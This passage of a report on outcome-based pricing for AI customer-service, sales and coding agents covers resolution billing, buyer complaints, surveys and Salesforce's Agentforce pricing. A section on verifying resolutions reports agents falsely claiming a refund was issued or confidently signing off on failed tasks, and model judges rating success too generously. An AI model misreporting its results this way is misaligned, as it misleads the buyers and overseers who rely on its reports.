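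A buyer can use the formula to decide how much a stricter rule is worth. If Zendesk charged $1.50 and never billed a false resolution, Fin would still cost less per solved problem unless more than 34% of Fin's resolutions were false. HubSpot's $0.50 fee works out to less than $1.24 per solved problem until about 60% of its resolutions are false. A buyer who cares only about the fee could reasonably choose a loose rule at a low price, but more of that buyer's customers would leave without help, which the formula doesn't measure.

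The formula also leaves out mistakes in the buyer's favour. In the Zendesk example, suppose 10% of the 400 verified resolutions were false. The buyer has then paid $600 for 360 solved problems, or $1.67 each. If the agent also solved 50 of the 200 contained cases, the buyer has paid $600 for 410 solved problems, or $1.46 each.

No independent study appears to have measured *f* for any of these vendors. The closest evidence is a set of complaints from buyers, mostly made in 2024, when Zendesk was introducing its per-resolution prices. Buyers complained in the replies to *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a forum thread that James (2024), who works at Zendesk, had opened for feedback.

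One buyer in the thread found that in about 60% of the conversations Zendesk counted as resolved, the end customer had simply left. Some of those people presumably had their answer, so the figure doesn't show how many conversations failed. Another buyer put false resolutions at half or more, and a third buyer considered only about 10% of the conversations resolved. The most detailed check came from a buyer whose agent had 2,100 resolutions in 30 days, of which end customers had confirmed only 401. The buyer reviewed a week's worth, 192 conversations, and said that at least 40% would have led to a serious talk with the employee if a human had handled them.

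A different buyer tested the automatic emails on about 100 tickets and found that roughly 30% were not truly resolved. The buyer gave the example of a request that arrives at 6:30 on a Thursday morning in a busy season. The end customer opens a suggested article, but it doesn't help, so they wait. An employee replies at about 10 on Monday, more than 72 hours later, and by then Zendesk has recorded a resolution.

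These numbers can't be used as *f* today, because the buyers were unhappy enough to post, they applied their own standards, and Zendesk has since changed the rules. In May 2024 it announced a fix for conversations that ended with the bot failing to understand the request. In August 2025 a Zendesk employee wrote in the thread that AI would evaluate a new email agent's conversations, and in May 2026 Zendesk stopped charging for one type of automatic reply. Still, the complaints show that silence alone can be a poor test of resolution.

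### How well do language models judge a resolution?

The accuracy of Zendesk's check depends on the model that performs it, and Zendesk doesn't appear to have published an error rate. Research on models that do similar checks gives mixed results.

The least encouraging result comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), written by researchers at Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software. People and two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 242 retail and telecom conversations with voice agents. One measure was whether the agent achieved the end customer's goal despite speech-recognition errors. On this measure, the models' average scores were 1.5 to 2.6 times the human scores in retail and 3.8 to 8.5 times in telecom. The models also rated the user's experience about twice as highly as people did.

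Those gaps probably overstate the problem for chat, where the agent can't mishear anyone. The human scorers also disagreed more about goal achievement than about anything else. In one batch of retail conversations, one scorer averaged 0.65 while the other two averaged 0.20 and 0.26. If people can't agree on whether an agent achieved its goal, the question itself is part of the problem. Still, overly generous scoring is the error that matters most to a buyer who pays for each conversation the model accepts.

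In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, a language model's labels for customer-service chats matched human labels more than 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was above 0.8. But the labels included things like the end customer's mood, which may be easier to read from a chat than whether a problem went away. Even on mood, the model missed some quiet frustration. When an end customer wrote "Hello" and asked why a promotion wasn't working, the model rated the mood neutral, while the human reviewers, who knew the business, saw mild annoyance.

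*Mind the Goal* (2025) is closer to the billing question, because its models had to split chatbot conversations into goals, judge the quality of each turn and find the cause of any failure. Human reviewers fully agreed with the models in about 75% of cases. The paper attributes the disagreements to instructions that were ambiguous to both people and models.

A judge's bias can matter more than its overall accuracy. Suppose the customer stops replying in 1,000 conversations, and the agent has solved the problem in 700 of them.

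- With no check, the vendor bills all 1,000, and 30% are false. At $1.50 each, a solved problem costs $2.14.
- A judge that is right 85% of the time about both kinds passes 595 solved and 45 unsolved conversations. About 7% of the bill is false, and a solved problem costs $1.61.
- A generous judge passes 95% of the solved conversations and half of the unsolved ones, or 665 and 150. About 18% of the bill is false, and a solved problem costs $1.84.

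The generous judge classifies 815 of the 1,000 conversations correctly, only slightly fewer than the even-handed judge's 850, but it accepts more than three times as many false resolutions. It is still much better for the buyer than no check at all.

The transcript also leaves out facts that would settle some cases. An agent can write that it has issued a refund when it has not. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes one way to check this on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks from Sierra, which is to compare the database after the conversation with the state it should be in. The paper calls judging from transcripts without such information common practice. A buyer could check refunds and address changes against its own order system, but that wouldn't show whether the agent had resolved a question about how to clean a kettle.

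Vendors could test their judges on conversations whose true result they already know. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) assembled 295 tau2-bench runs for this purpose, about a third of them false successes. In one of its tests, the judge sees only the user's requests and the output of the software tools, so the agent's confident sign-off can't influence the verdict. Buyers would learn more from the published results of a similar test of Zendesk's judge than they do from the word "verified".

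### Who gets to define success?

TechTarget's *Customer service AI pricing just turned into the biggest shell game* objects that vendors define the outcomes they charge for, and that their definitions differ, so buyers struggle to compare prices. Rebecca Wettemann, founder of the research firm Valoir, told TechTarget that outcome pricing will remain a problem until buyers can continuously monitor whether the AI is doing its job. The Pricing Conundrum argues that neither silence nor an automated check shows whether a shopper was satisfied or gave up.

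Vendors reply that buyers can check the charges themselves. Intercom lets them open every conversation they were charged for. In May 2026, Zendesk added a table that lists each billed resolution with its date, type and, where one exists, ticket number (Zendesk, 2026). Zendesk also shows how it classified a conversation and why. Raje told Martin that if a buyer disputes a bill, Salesforce can supply session counts and full transcripts "to verify the rules were applied correctly".

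Buyers can read transcripts to check for miscounting, but this doesn't resolve complaints about the rule itself. In the broken kettle case, the transcript would show that the vendor applied its rule correctly. Only someone who knows the business would notice that the returns page was out of date, and someone would have to ask the shopper or search for a later phone call to learn that the shopper gave up.

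A buyer can estimate *f* from a random sample of billed conversations. If *f* is about 20%, measuring it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 246 conversations. The human scorers in Singh and colleagues' study needed 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, but they were scoring a dozen measures. If checking only for false resolutions took three minutes per conversation, the sample would take about 12 hours. For the buyer with 6,000 Fin resolutions a month, a 20% false resolution rate costs $1,188 a month in fees, so a check every year or so is easily worth the time. For a shop with 100 resolutions a month, the same rate costs only about $20 a month, so it will probably have to trust the vendor.

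Buyers have some influence over the definition. They can set Fin's escalation rules and HubSpot's handoff phrases to catch more unhappy people, which changes which conversations are billable. Large buyers can negotiate the outcome itself with vendors such as Sierra. Mitchell describes another vendor, Retell AI, that lets the buyer define success in a quality-checking tool and sets its price accordingly. A buyer with that much say could insist on a 30-day wait, but the vendor would then be paid a month later and bear the risk of every repeat call, so it would probably charge more for each resolution.

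## What other work is sold by result?

Outside customer support, few vendors charge for results, and some that advertise outcome-based pricing bill for an earlier step, such as recommending a person to contact. The strongest examples are in payments, where it is clear whether the money was recovered. Coding agents and products sold as "AI employees" are mostly priced at a flat fee or in credits.

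### Sales leads

The buyer pays $9.99 when Fin matches a prospect to the buyer's criteria and sends them to the next step. Sher lists three such steps: booking a call with the sales team, starting a trial, and signing up without a salesperson. All three cost the same, although a booked call may be worth far more to the buyer than a trial the prospect forgets about. If a prospect only wants to know about prices or plans, the buyer pays $0.99 for an ordinary resolution.

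The $0.99 fee for disqualifying a prospect raises the effective price of a qualified lead. Suppose Fin judges 600 prospects in a month, qualifying 100 and disqualifying 500. The bill is $1,494, or $14.94 per qualified lead. If only 20 of the 600 qualify, the bill falls to $774, but each qualified lead costs $38.70. A buyer whose advertising attracts the wrong people pays more per lead, although each disqualification spares a salesperson a pointless call.

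HubSpot's $1 charge comes earlier in the process, when its agent recommends a lead. Activant calls the unit a "qualified lead recommended for outreach", but HubSpot's announcement does not use the word "qualified". The new price is still simpler than the old one, which CMSWire's *HubSpot Shifts Breeze AI Agents to Pay-Per-Result Pricing* describes as a monthly charge for every enrolled contact. Buyers now pay once for each recommended lead, even if the lead never replies, instead of paying again each month.

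### Payments and finance

Riskified screens online orders for fraud and, according to Bain, guarantees the orders it approves against chargebacks, in which a bank takes back a shop's payment after the cardholder disputes it. Its fee is a percentage of the approved orders. The shop owes the fee before anyone knows whether an order was genuine, so the fee alone would be output pricing, but the guarantee moves the risk of a bad approval to Riskified.

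Riskified's terms are closer to insurance than to a success fee, because it risks more than a support vendor does. At a hypothetical fee of 0.5%, it would earn $1 on a $200 order. If the order were fraudulent and the guarantee covered all of it, Riskified would lose $200, as much as it would earn on 200 good orders. When Fin fails, Intercom loses a $0.99 fee and a few cents of computing.

With the same numbers, the vendor has a reason to decline some orders the shop would want. An order with a 1% chance of fraud would cost the vendor $2 on average and earn it $1, but a shop that makes $60 on each $200 sale would happily accept it. BillingPlatform's *Outcome-Based Pricing for AI* argues that fraud approvals suit outcome pricing because the shop can see each one in its own system. But the shop can't easily see which of the declined orders were genuine, so it would need separate terms on how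 many orders the vendor approves.

HighRadius sells software that helps companies collect what their customers owe them. Activant reports that HighRadius now charges a fraction of the client's savings, while Bain says only that HighRadius is testing pricing tied to outcomes. Savings are harder to bill than approved orders because someone has to estimate what the client would have spent otherwise. Suppose a client's collection costs fall from $1 million to $800,000 and the vendor bills 20% of the savings, or $40,000. If falling sales would have cut those costs to $900,000 anyway, the vendor has earned only $20,000.

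Two companies in Activant's survey use a pricing method that predates AI. Dex takes a success fee of 20–30%, as executive search firms do when a client hires their candidate. Avoca charges based on the gross value of the jobs booked. Buyers already understand such fees, so these vendors have less to explain.

### Claims and other cases

Pegasystems, which sells software for automating business processes, charges a fixed fee for each completed case, such as an insurance claim or a payment dispute. Its finance chief, Ken Stillwell, told CIO Dive that pricing on completed work "cannot be disputed". Cases resolved by AI can cost slightly more, which implies that the buyer also pays for cases that people finish. Pegasystems itself pays for the AI models, and keeps that cost down partly by choosing a cheaper model when it is good enough for the task.

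Two parts of Bain's definition conflict. Bain counts a completed business process as an outcome, but its test is whether the vendor gets paid when the work is bad. An insurer that wrongly rejects a claim has still completed the case. Unless the contract says otherwise, the insurer owes the vendor's fee and then pays again to deal with the appeal. Nobody disputes that the case is closed, even if they dispute the decision, and the fee apparently doesn't depend on whether the decision was right.

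VerifiedThreat, a cybersecurity firm, has a pricing arrangement for results it can't achieve alone. Its agents can monitor a client's weaknesses, but the client has to fix them. If the client does nothing, its bill stays flat, even though VerifiedThreat has to do more monitoring. If the client fixes problems, it earns credits that reduce its bill, in effect paying it for its share of the result.

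### "AI employees"

Several companies sell AI sales agents as workers. Their best-known job is sales development representative, a junior salesperson who finds prospects and tries to arrange first meetings with them. 11x sells one called Alice. 11x's *Alice Pricing* lists an entry plan starting at $3,750 a month, billed annually, for up to 2,000 new prospects. That comes to $45,000 a year, although the company's FAQ still lists $36,000.

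Alice costs about $1.88 per prospect if the buyer uses the whole allowance, and twice that if it uses half. 11x stresses that the price is the same whether Alice contacts a prospect three times or thirty. The price is also the same if nobody replies. Julian, the company's agent for incoming enquiries, starts at $5,333 a month for 2,000 calls or $2,417 for 3,000 chats, regardless of the results. In this report's terms, both agents are priced by output and sold as capacity.

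The price resembles a salary mainly in the sales pitch. 11x compares Alice with a human representative, who it says costs $8,000 to $12,000 a month including benefits, tools and management. In an earlier press release, 11x (2024) promised that each digital worker would replace the work of 11 full-time employees. By the company's figures, 11 representatives would cost at least $88,000 a month, more than 23 times the entry price. The comparison is a little unfair because the entry plan is the smallest 11x sells, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the promise.

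Artisan sells a similar agent called Ava. Its plans are called "Intern" and "Employee", but they are bundles of credits. *Artisan AI Pricing*, written by Warmly, a competitor, lists $250 a month for 12,000 credits and $600 for 30,000, and the software directory GetApp lists the same figures. A full campaign uses about 22 credits per person contacted, so the $600 plan reaches about 1,360 people a month, at 44 cents each. Mailboxes and phone numbers cost extra.

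*Artisan Pricing* (Sultan, 2026), published by 11x, reports Artisan's estimate that this plan will produce 4 to 30 positive replies a month. At that rate, each positive reply would cost $20 to $150, and 0.3% to 2.2% of the people Ava contacts would reply positively. The buyer bears this sevenfold uncertainty under Artisan's terms, whereas a vendor charging per positive reply would have to bear it itself.

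In *11x pricing and reviews (2026)*, Artisan's chief executive, Carmichael-Jack, describes the credits as payment for "work performed". One small part of the product does charge by result, since looking up a contact's email address or phone number costs credits only if the search succeeds. Carmichael-Jack also reports that over 90% of customers run Ava fully autonomously. But Artisan's price list, as reproduced by Warmly and GetApp, marks "full self-driving Ava" as still to come, so Ava may be less autonomous than "fully autonomously" suggests.

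The rest of the market looks much the same. Resident's *AI Employee for Sales* (2026), a promotional list of seven products, includes Lindy, which costs $49.99 per user per month, and AiSDR, which charges per person prospected. HubSpot, which charges a dollar per lead, comes closest on the list to payment by result. NordX AI promises a refund if its "AI employees" have no measurable effect on revenue, and calls such terms rare. Its press release reports 45 new paying customers from a list of 1,000 dormant contacts. There was no comparison group, so some of the 45 might have come back anyway, and the release doesn't specify how much revenue would rule out a refund.

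There is little good evidence about how well these products work. 11x claimed in 2024 that Alice got three times the response rate of human representatives, but gave no details of the comparison. For Artisan, Sultan reports an average of 3.9 out of 5 from 22 reviews on the software site G2, with 72% giving five stars and 13% giving one. The complaints include generic emails and unproductive meetings. Gartner's *Artisan Ava* includes a review from a customer in education who cancelled after the first month.

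Neither 11x nor Artisan appears to publish its renewal rate. This rate would matter more than usual because a buyer on a flat fee can respond to poor results only by leaving, and a buyer on an annual contract has to wait to do that.

### Coding agents

Makers of coding agents charge for effort rather than results, though the agents might look like good candidates for outcome pricing because they can work alone for hours and produce something a buyer can test. Cognition sells Devin, an agent that takes a programming task and returns finished code for review. Cognition's *New self-serve plans for Devin* (2026) lists individual plans at $20 and $200 a month, each with a usage quota, and a minimum spend of $80 for teams. Buyers who exceed the quota pay according to what the underlying AI model costs for each run.

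According to eesel AI's *Devin Fusion pricing*, large companies pay in "Agent Compute Units", which Cognition defines as a measure of "agent effort". No plan refunds buyers whose programmers reject the code. Cognition's main explanation is that its products use a lot of computing and it wants prices to reflect that. It also gave buyers more control over when Devin reviews their code automatically, because it did not want the bills to feel open-ended.

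Coding agents have become large businesses while charging for effort. Amplifying's *Devin vs Claude Code* puts Cognition's annualized revenue at $492 million and that of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at more than $2.5 billion. Claude Code starts at $20 a month, with a limit on usage in each five-hour window. The earlier estimate for Fin was about $78 million a year from support resolutions at list price, so the largest AI agent businesses seem to have grown without charging by result.

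### OpenAI and a share of discoveries

OpenAI's finance chief expects new ways of charging as AI moves into scientific research, drug discovery, energy and financial modelling. "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created," Friar (2026) wrote that January in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She names no rates or customers, and doesn't say which products would be sold on these terms.

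Friar was more specific on OpenAI's podcast, where she said that if OpenAI licensed its technology for drug discovery and the drug sold well, OpenAI would receive a portion of the sales, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*. Efrati's headline in The Information, *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries*, is stronger, but Friar's text describes a direction for the business and does not claim a share of what ordinary users invent.

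Her essay also uses the word "outcome" loosely. It says spending on OpenAI's API "grows in direct proportion to outcomes delivered", but the API mostly charges by the token, whatever the result.

A royalty on a drug would be a real outcome fee. OpenAI and the drug company would agree on a percentage before the research began and apply it to sales, which they can count, so they would not have to argue over how much of the discovery came from the model. But OpenAI would have to wait years for clinical trials and would earn nothing from the many candidate drugs that fail.

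### What each buyer pays for

| Product | The buyer pays for | Price | Type of pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin for Sales | A qualified or disqualified prospect | $9.99 or $0.99 | Outcome, by the buyer's criteria |
| HubSpot, prospecting agent | A recommended lead | $1 | Output |
| Riskified | An approved order, with a guarantee | A percentage of the order | Outcome, because of the guarantee |
| HighRadius | Savings | A fraction of the savings | Outcome |
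| Pegasystems | A completed case | Fixed fee, not public | Output, unless the contract covers wrong decisions |
| 11x, Alice | Prospects, up to a monthly limit | From $3,750 a month | Output, sold as capacity |
| Artisan, Ava | Credits | From $250 a month | Usage, sold as capacity |
| Cognition, Devin | A quota, then extra usage | From $20 a month | Usage |

### Why has it spread so little?

Bain finds that only about 10% of the AI vendors it looked at use outcome-based meters, and AlixPartners' *Outcome-based software pricing* finds that outcome pricing is the main model at four of 65 software companies. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) explains why outcome pricing is rare with a grid from *Charging for Intelligence*, a book by the pricing specialist Madhavan Ramanujam. The grid's two axes are autonomy and attribution, which is how clearly a result comes from the software.

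| | Hard to attribute the result | Easy to attribute the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Software works mostly alone** | Usage pricing (OpenAI's programming interface) | Outcome pricing (Sierra) |
| **People do most of the work** | Seat pricing (traditional business software) | Seats plus usage (the code editor Cursor) |

Sierra argues that outcome pricing works only in the top right of its grid. If people do most of the work, the vendor is selling a tool. If nobody can trace the result to the software, the two sides end up in "endless debate". Sierra benefits from a grid that puts its own product in the best corner, but it admits that outcome pricing is harder to run than the alternatives.

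The grid fits most of the cases above. Alice works largely alone, but a sale that begins with its email also depends on the salesperson, the product and the price, so 11x charges by volume. Pegasystems fits less well, because it charges per case even when people do some of the work. Apparently a buyer and a vendor can agree on a fee per finished item even when the AI isn't highly autonomous, as long as the fee doesn't depend on whether the AI or a person finished it.

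Bain uses three conditions instead of two. The result has to be observable to both sides, attributable to the vendor's product, and contractible, which in practice means that the parties can define and price it in advance. Bain thinks customer support often meets all three and most other work doesn't.

Recovering chargebacks comes close to meeting the conditions for selling work by result. If a vendor's software gathers the evidence for a disputed payment and files the shop's reply by itself, the shop can see the result in its own bank account, and neither the shop nor the vendor decides who wins. A share of the recovered money is also easy to write into a contract.

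Attribution is the weaker point, because the shop might have won some disputes without the software. Suppose it has 100 disputes of $80 each and used to win 20 of them. With the software it wins 40 and recovers $3,200, and the vendor takes a hypothetical 25% share, or $800. Only $1,600 of the recovered money is new, so the vendor's fee is half of what the software added. The shop is still $800 better off and has saved its staff the paperwork, so it has little reason to argue about paying for the 20 disputes it would probably have won anyway.

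Software engineering fails more than one of the conditions for selling work by result. A buyer can see that its programmers accepted a piece of code, but a hidden fault may take months to appear. If a task goes wrong, the cause may be the agent, an unclear request or the buyer's older code. Tasks also vary too much for a single price, since correcting a spelling mistake and rebuilding a payment system can each end in one accepted change.

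With code, the buyer's programmers would also judge the work, whereas a bank decides whether a chargeback succeeds and a support vendor usually applies its own rule. The programmers could reject a change, learn from it and write their own version without paying, and the vendor would bear the whole cost of the attempt. If an attempt costs $10 in computing and programmers accept half, the vendor has to earn $20 from each accepted change to break even. A failed support conversation costs cents.

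More capable agents would fail less often and move coding up the grid, but they wouldn't settle who caused a result or what it was worth. The cause is also hard to establish in marketing, where an advertisement, an email and a salesperson may all have reached a customer before the sale. Bain notes that companies often dispute which of them deserves the credit.

*AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing* (2026) gives one reason to expect more outcome contracts. When a consulting firm installs an agent in a client's own systems, the agent continuously records its accuracy, its decisions and changes in sales. The client can then see results it once had to take on trust. This helps with Bain's first condition more than the second, because a record can show that sales rose after the agent was installed without showing that the agent caused the rise.

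Even a result that meets all three conditions can be awkward to bill. Activant points out that a vendor may wait weeks to learn whether it won a chargeback, and by then it has closed its books for the month of the original payment. American accounting rules generally let a vendor record an outcome fee as revenue only once it has verified the outcome, and they require it to allow for the chance that it will have to reverse the fee. HighRadius complains that these rules were "not designed for innovation".

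Negotiating the terms also takes time. Paul Fisher, who runs information technology at Seton Hall University, pays an outsourced help desk per call or chat. Fisher told CIO Dive that paying only for satisfactory outcomes might save money, but that both sides would have to define those outcomes very specifically. For a small contract, the extra negotiation could easily cost more than the buyer saves by not paying for failures.

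Parloa, which makes AI customer-service agents, objects to outcome-based pricing. According to Activant, Parloa argues that vendors charge extra because they can't be sure how many results they will be credited with, and that they keep charging extra after performance has stabilized. If the agent learns to finish a task in four minutes instead of eight, the vendor's costs fall but the buyer's bill stays the same. A buyer could respond by renegotiating the price each year.

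Verdantix's *OpenAI Trials Outcome-Based Pricing* (2026) finds many vendors moving towards hybrid pricing, a compromise that combines a predictable fee with some protection for the vendor's margin. HP is considering a different mix for its software that manages companies' computers. It would charge per seat and guarantee that the buyer will have fewer support tickets or spend less on replacing equipment. HP told CIO Dive that most early adopters won't see such terms until mid-to-late 2027.

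## How many buyers choose to pay by result, and why?

Few buyers pay by result so far, although many more say they would consider it. Surveys of actual use put outcome pricing between about 5% and 23%, while surveys of interest range from 7% to 76%. Much of the spread comes from differences in whom the researchers asked and what they counted.

### What the surveys counted

Bain's figure of 10% is the share of vendors that charge mainly by result. It covers companies founded around AI and older software companies that have added metered AI charges to their per-seat pricing. About 55% of these vendors charge mainly for output and about 35% for effort. A vendor with ten customers counts as much as one with ten thousand, so the figure doesn't show what share of buyers pay by result.

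ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) also covers sellers, but its figure is more than twice as high. The investment firm surveyed over 300 executives at software companies building AI products and found that 23% used outcome pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. A company could count under several pricing models, and the average number rose from 1.5 to 1.7, according to SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy*. Outcome pricing's share of all the models in use therefore rose from about 12% (18/150) to 14% (23/170).

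Those shares are close to Bain's 10%, and they suggest much of the rise came from companies adding another way to charge. Few seem to have given up subscriptions, since 57% still used them, compared with 58% in ICONIQ's earlier edition, *2026 State of AI* (2026).

Gartner's figures cover services, where people may do much of the work. Tom Coshow, a Gartner analyst, told CIO Dive that 19% of services buyers use outcome terms, as do 13% of service agreements on the seller's side. These figures can both be right, because a buyer with outcome terms in only one of twenty agreements still counts as a buyer who uses them. Coshow called the increase so far "more buzz than reality", and Gartner expects fewer than 25% of technology companies' services contracts to have outcome terms through 2031.

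HFS Research's *CX buyers want outcome-based pricing, yet their contracts still pay for effort* shows the widest gap between interest and use. Among companies that buy customer-experience services, such as outsourced call centres, 76% were open to outcome pricing or to sharing gains with the supplier. Only 5% had a main contract priced that way, while 72% paid mainly by the unit or for time and materials. Buyers can express interest in a survey without committing to a contract, so the 76% is best read as an upper limit.

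Futurum's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* reports, from a survey of 830 software decision-makers, that 18.7% of enterprises now use outcome pricing and 17.1% use per-user pricing. It's hard to believe that so few enterprises pay per user for any of their software, so these figures may be for the pricing buyers prefer rather than the pricing they use.

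### What buyers say they prefer

In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked 100 chief information officers which pricing they preferred for an AI application. According to L.E.K. Consulting, 39% chose usage-based pricing, 23% a hybrid, 21% pricing per seat and 15% outcome-based pricing. Activant Capital cites a Piper Sandler survey in which only 7% of enterprises preferred outcome-based pricing. In contrast, IDC's *CIO Pulse Survey IT Budgeting AI Pricing Preferences and Expectations* (2025) found that chief information officers leaned towards hybrid and outcome-based pricing for AI, but only 72 people took part.

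The research firm Futurum has repeatedly asked buyers how they prefer to pay, and the results have varied. Its best-known result comes from a survey in the first half of 2026, in which 43% preferred to pay by consumption and 27% by outcome (Kirkpatrick, *Are Outcome-Based and Hybrid AI Pricing Models Rewriting the Vendor Playbook?*, 2026). *The Pricing Split* (Kirkpatrick, August 2026) reports newer results that separate AI from other software. Among buyers whose vendors bill for AI separately, 42.3% preferred to pay for it by the seat, 36.6% by consumption and 21.1% by outcome. For core software, seats were the least popular choice, at 12.6%.

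Kirkpatrick says buyers accept a variable bill for core software because they have a decade of experience with its cost, but want a ceiling on the bill for an AI feature because they have little idea what it could cost in a bad month.

Some of the contrast may come from differences between the questions. Kirkpatrick describes five options in both cases, yet the shares for three of them add up to 100% for AI and 64% for core software. Leaving out the other two options would raise the share for seats in core software to about 20%, still less than half the share for seats in AI.

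The trend over time is also unclear. In the first half of 2025, Futurum found that 31% of buyers preferred outcome pricing for generative AI features and 20% preferred to pay per user. By August 2026, preference for outcome pricing had fallen by a third and preference for per-user pricing had doubled. But Kirkpatrick also writes that preference for outcome pricing nearly doubled within a year to 27%, presumably in answer to a broader question. Futurum's advice to vendors has changed too. It earlier recommended subscriptions for core software and consumption pricing for AI, roughly the reverse of its position in August. Many buyers probably don't have a settled preference yet.

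| Source | Whom it covers | What it measures | Outcome pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain | AI vendors | Meter relied on | 10% |
| ICONIQ | Software companies building AI products | Any use | 23% |
| Gartner, in CIO Dive | Services buyers; service agreements | Use | 19%; 13% |
| HFS Research | Buyers of customer-experience services | Main contract; openness | 5%; 76% |
| Kirkpatrick, May 2026 | Business software buyers | Preference | 27% |
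| Kirkpatrick, August 2026 | Buyers whose vendors bill AI separately | Preference for AI | 21% |
| Andreessen Horowitz, in L.E.K. Consulting | 100 chief information officers | Preference for AI applications | 15% |
| Piper Sandler, in Activant Capital | Enterprises | Preference | 7% |

### Two years of Agentforce pricing

Buyers' behavior under different prices should be better evidence than their answers to researchers. Salesforce has offered its Agentforce agents under all four types of meter since 2024, so its experience is the closest thing to a public test.

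Salesforce began with output pricing. Moore reported a starting price of $2 per conversation in *Salesforce unveils its Agentforce future of AI to the world*. According to TNW, Salesforce charged this for every 24-hour session, resolved or not, and customers found it expensive and impossible to forecast. Salesforce later said it also moved away from this pricing because easy and difficult conversations cost the same.

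In May 2025, Salesforce (2025) introduced a price of $0.10 per action. In its example, a sales enquiry takes three to six actions and costs 30 to 60 cents. That was also a price cut of 70% to 85% for the enquiry, so a positive reaction from buyers would be weak evidence that they preferred paying per action. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, found the reaction largely positive. But one consultant, Steve Snell, compared the scheme to a 1991 mobile phone plan on which "every month's bill was an adventure into the great unknown".

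Charging by the action made the bill smaller but no easier to forecast, because a buyer now had to estimate both the number of conversations and the number of actions in each. Salesforce acknowledged this at the time. Customers had told it that usage across a large workforce was hard to plan and that they didn't want to buy too many credits, so it also announced licences with unlimited use for a fixed monthly fee per employee. Salesforce had therefore begun returning to per-user pricing some months before TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm* reported it in December 2025.

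That December, Benioff's explanation was that "customers have pushed for more flexibility", while TechRadar put more weight on predictability. Salesforce also had its own reasons to like per-seat pricing. Miguel Milano, then its chief revenue officer, expected most customers to employ more people, which would protect income from seats, and the company thought AI could justify charging three or four times as much.

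Outcome pricing arrived in July 2026 with Help Agent, at $2 per resolution. Mansfield, who writes about negotiating with software vendors, points out that the $2 carries over from the original 2024 price per conversation. Salesforce reported in August that the agent resolved 64% of conversations on the company's own help site. At that rate, a buyer would pay $1.28 per conversation, about a third less than in 2024.

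Salesforce says this pricing frees companies from forecasting consumption or overages. Companies no longer have to estimate the number of actions, but the number of resolutions is still uncertain.

Larger customers can negotiate custom contracts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026), citing The Information, describes Agentforce contracts with fees based on how much the AI increases revenue or cuts costs. On Salesforce's August 26 earnings call (Salesforce, 2026), Benioff said he had recently learned that some customers want to pay by user, some by consumption and some by outcome. He said Salesforce was too big to pick one and had to offer them all.

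Milano, by then chief operating officer, gave an example on the same call. A large American digital platform uses an agent to contact merchants who have registered but aren't selling anything, with 1,500 interactions a day. The platform had refused to commit money before trying the agent. Now that the platform had seen the value, Salesforce was offering it a choice between an outcome contract and an agreement for unlimited use. Milano did not say which the platform preferred.

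| From | Price | Who pays when the agent fails | What the buyer must forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2 per conversation | Buyer | Conversations |
| May 2025 | $0.10 per action | Buyer | Conversations and actions in each |
| Second half of 2025 | Licence per user, unlimited use | Buyer | Number of users |
| July 2026 | $2 per resolution | Salesforce | Conversations and resolution rate |
| 2026 | Share of revenue gained or costs saved | Mostly Salesforce, depending on the contract | Size of the gain |

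The newer prices did not replace the older ones. CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing* notes that buyers can still pay per conversation, per action or per user. In December 2026 Salesforce matched its pricing more closely to the work each agent does. MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reports that some editions of Salesforce's software now include an allowance for personal agents that act for one employee, while agents that work across a whole organisation use up credits. Credit consumption rose nearly 150% in one quarter. Premium licences that bundle AI also grew, to about 6% of the company's sales and service licences, according to Salesforce.

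Outcome fees are almost certainly a small part of Salesforce's revenue. S&P Global (2026) reported in September that more than 95% of the company's revenue was still "ratable", meaning recorded evenly over the life of a contract, even as it expanded consumption and outcome pricing. With expected revenue of about $46 billion this year, that leaves less than $2.3 billion that isn't ratable. Vendors usually record outcome fees only once the outcome has occurred, so these fees would be part of that remainder, along with other kinds of revenue.

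The Salesforce case is weak evidence of what buyers prefer. Customers who disliked the original price were rejecting an expensive form of output pricing, so their reaction doesn't show how they would have responded to paying by result. Salesforce also doesn't appear to have published how many customers now choose each option. The case does show that many buyers accept terms under which they pay for failures. Half of Agentforce bookings in the quarter to July 2026 came from customers buying more credits after using up what they had.

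### Why buyers like paying by result

The obvious attraction of paying by result is that the buyer doesn't pay for failures, but the saving is often small compared with what those failures cost. For the buyer with 10,000 conversations a month, if each one the agent fails to resolve costs $10 in staff time, a fall in the resolution rate from 60% to 40% raises staff costs by $20,000 a month. At $0.99 per resolution, the buyer's bill falls by $1,980, so the vendor bears about a tenth of the loss.

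Outcome-based pricing also makes a purchase easier to approve. TNW argues that a finance director can defend paying only when the product works, and that companies unable to forecast their bill tend to run a pilot indefinitely instead of signing. *Salesforce's new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* lists "pricing anxiety" as one of the two loudest complaints about Agentforce and describes payment per resolution as a direct answer to it. This reassurance probably matters most for new products, because a buyer with a year of its own results needs it less.

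Buyers can easily compare a price per result with the cost of labour, and O'Reilly says Fin's buyers often do. Comparing a price per million tokens with a wage requires several more assumptions. Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* predicts that buyers who think of an agent as a productive asset will stop asking about usage and ask what the agent will produce and what return it will earn.

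Fisher, the technology chief at Seton Hall, told CIO Dive that outcome terms give a supplier an incentive to "get it right", which might make the extra negotiation worthwhile.

### Why most buyers still pay some other way

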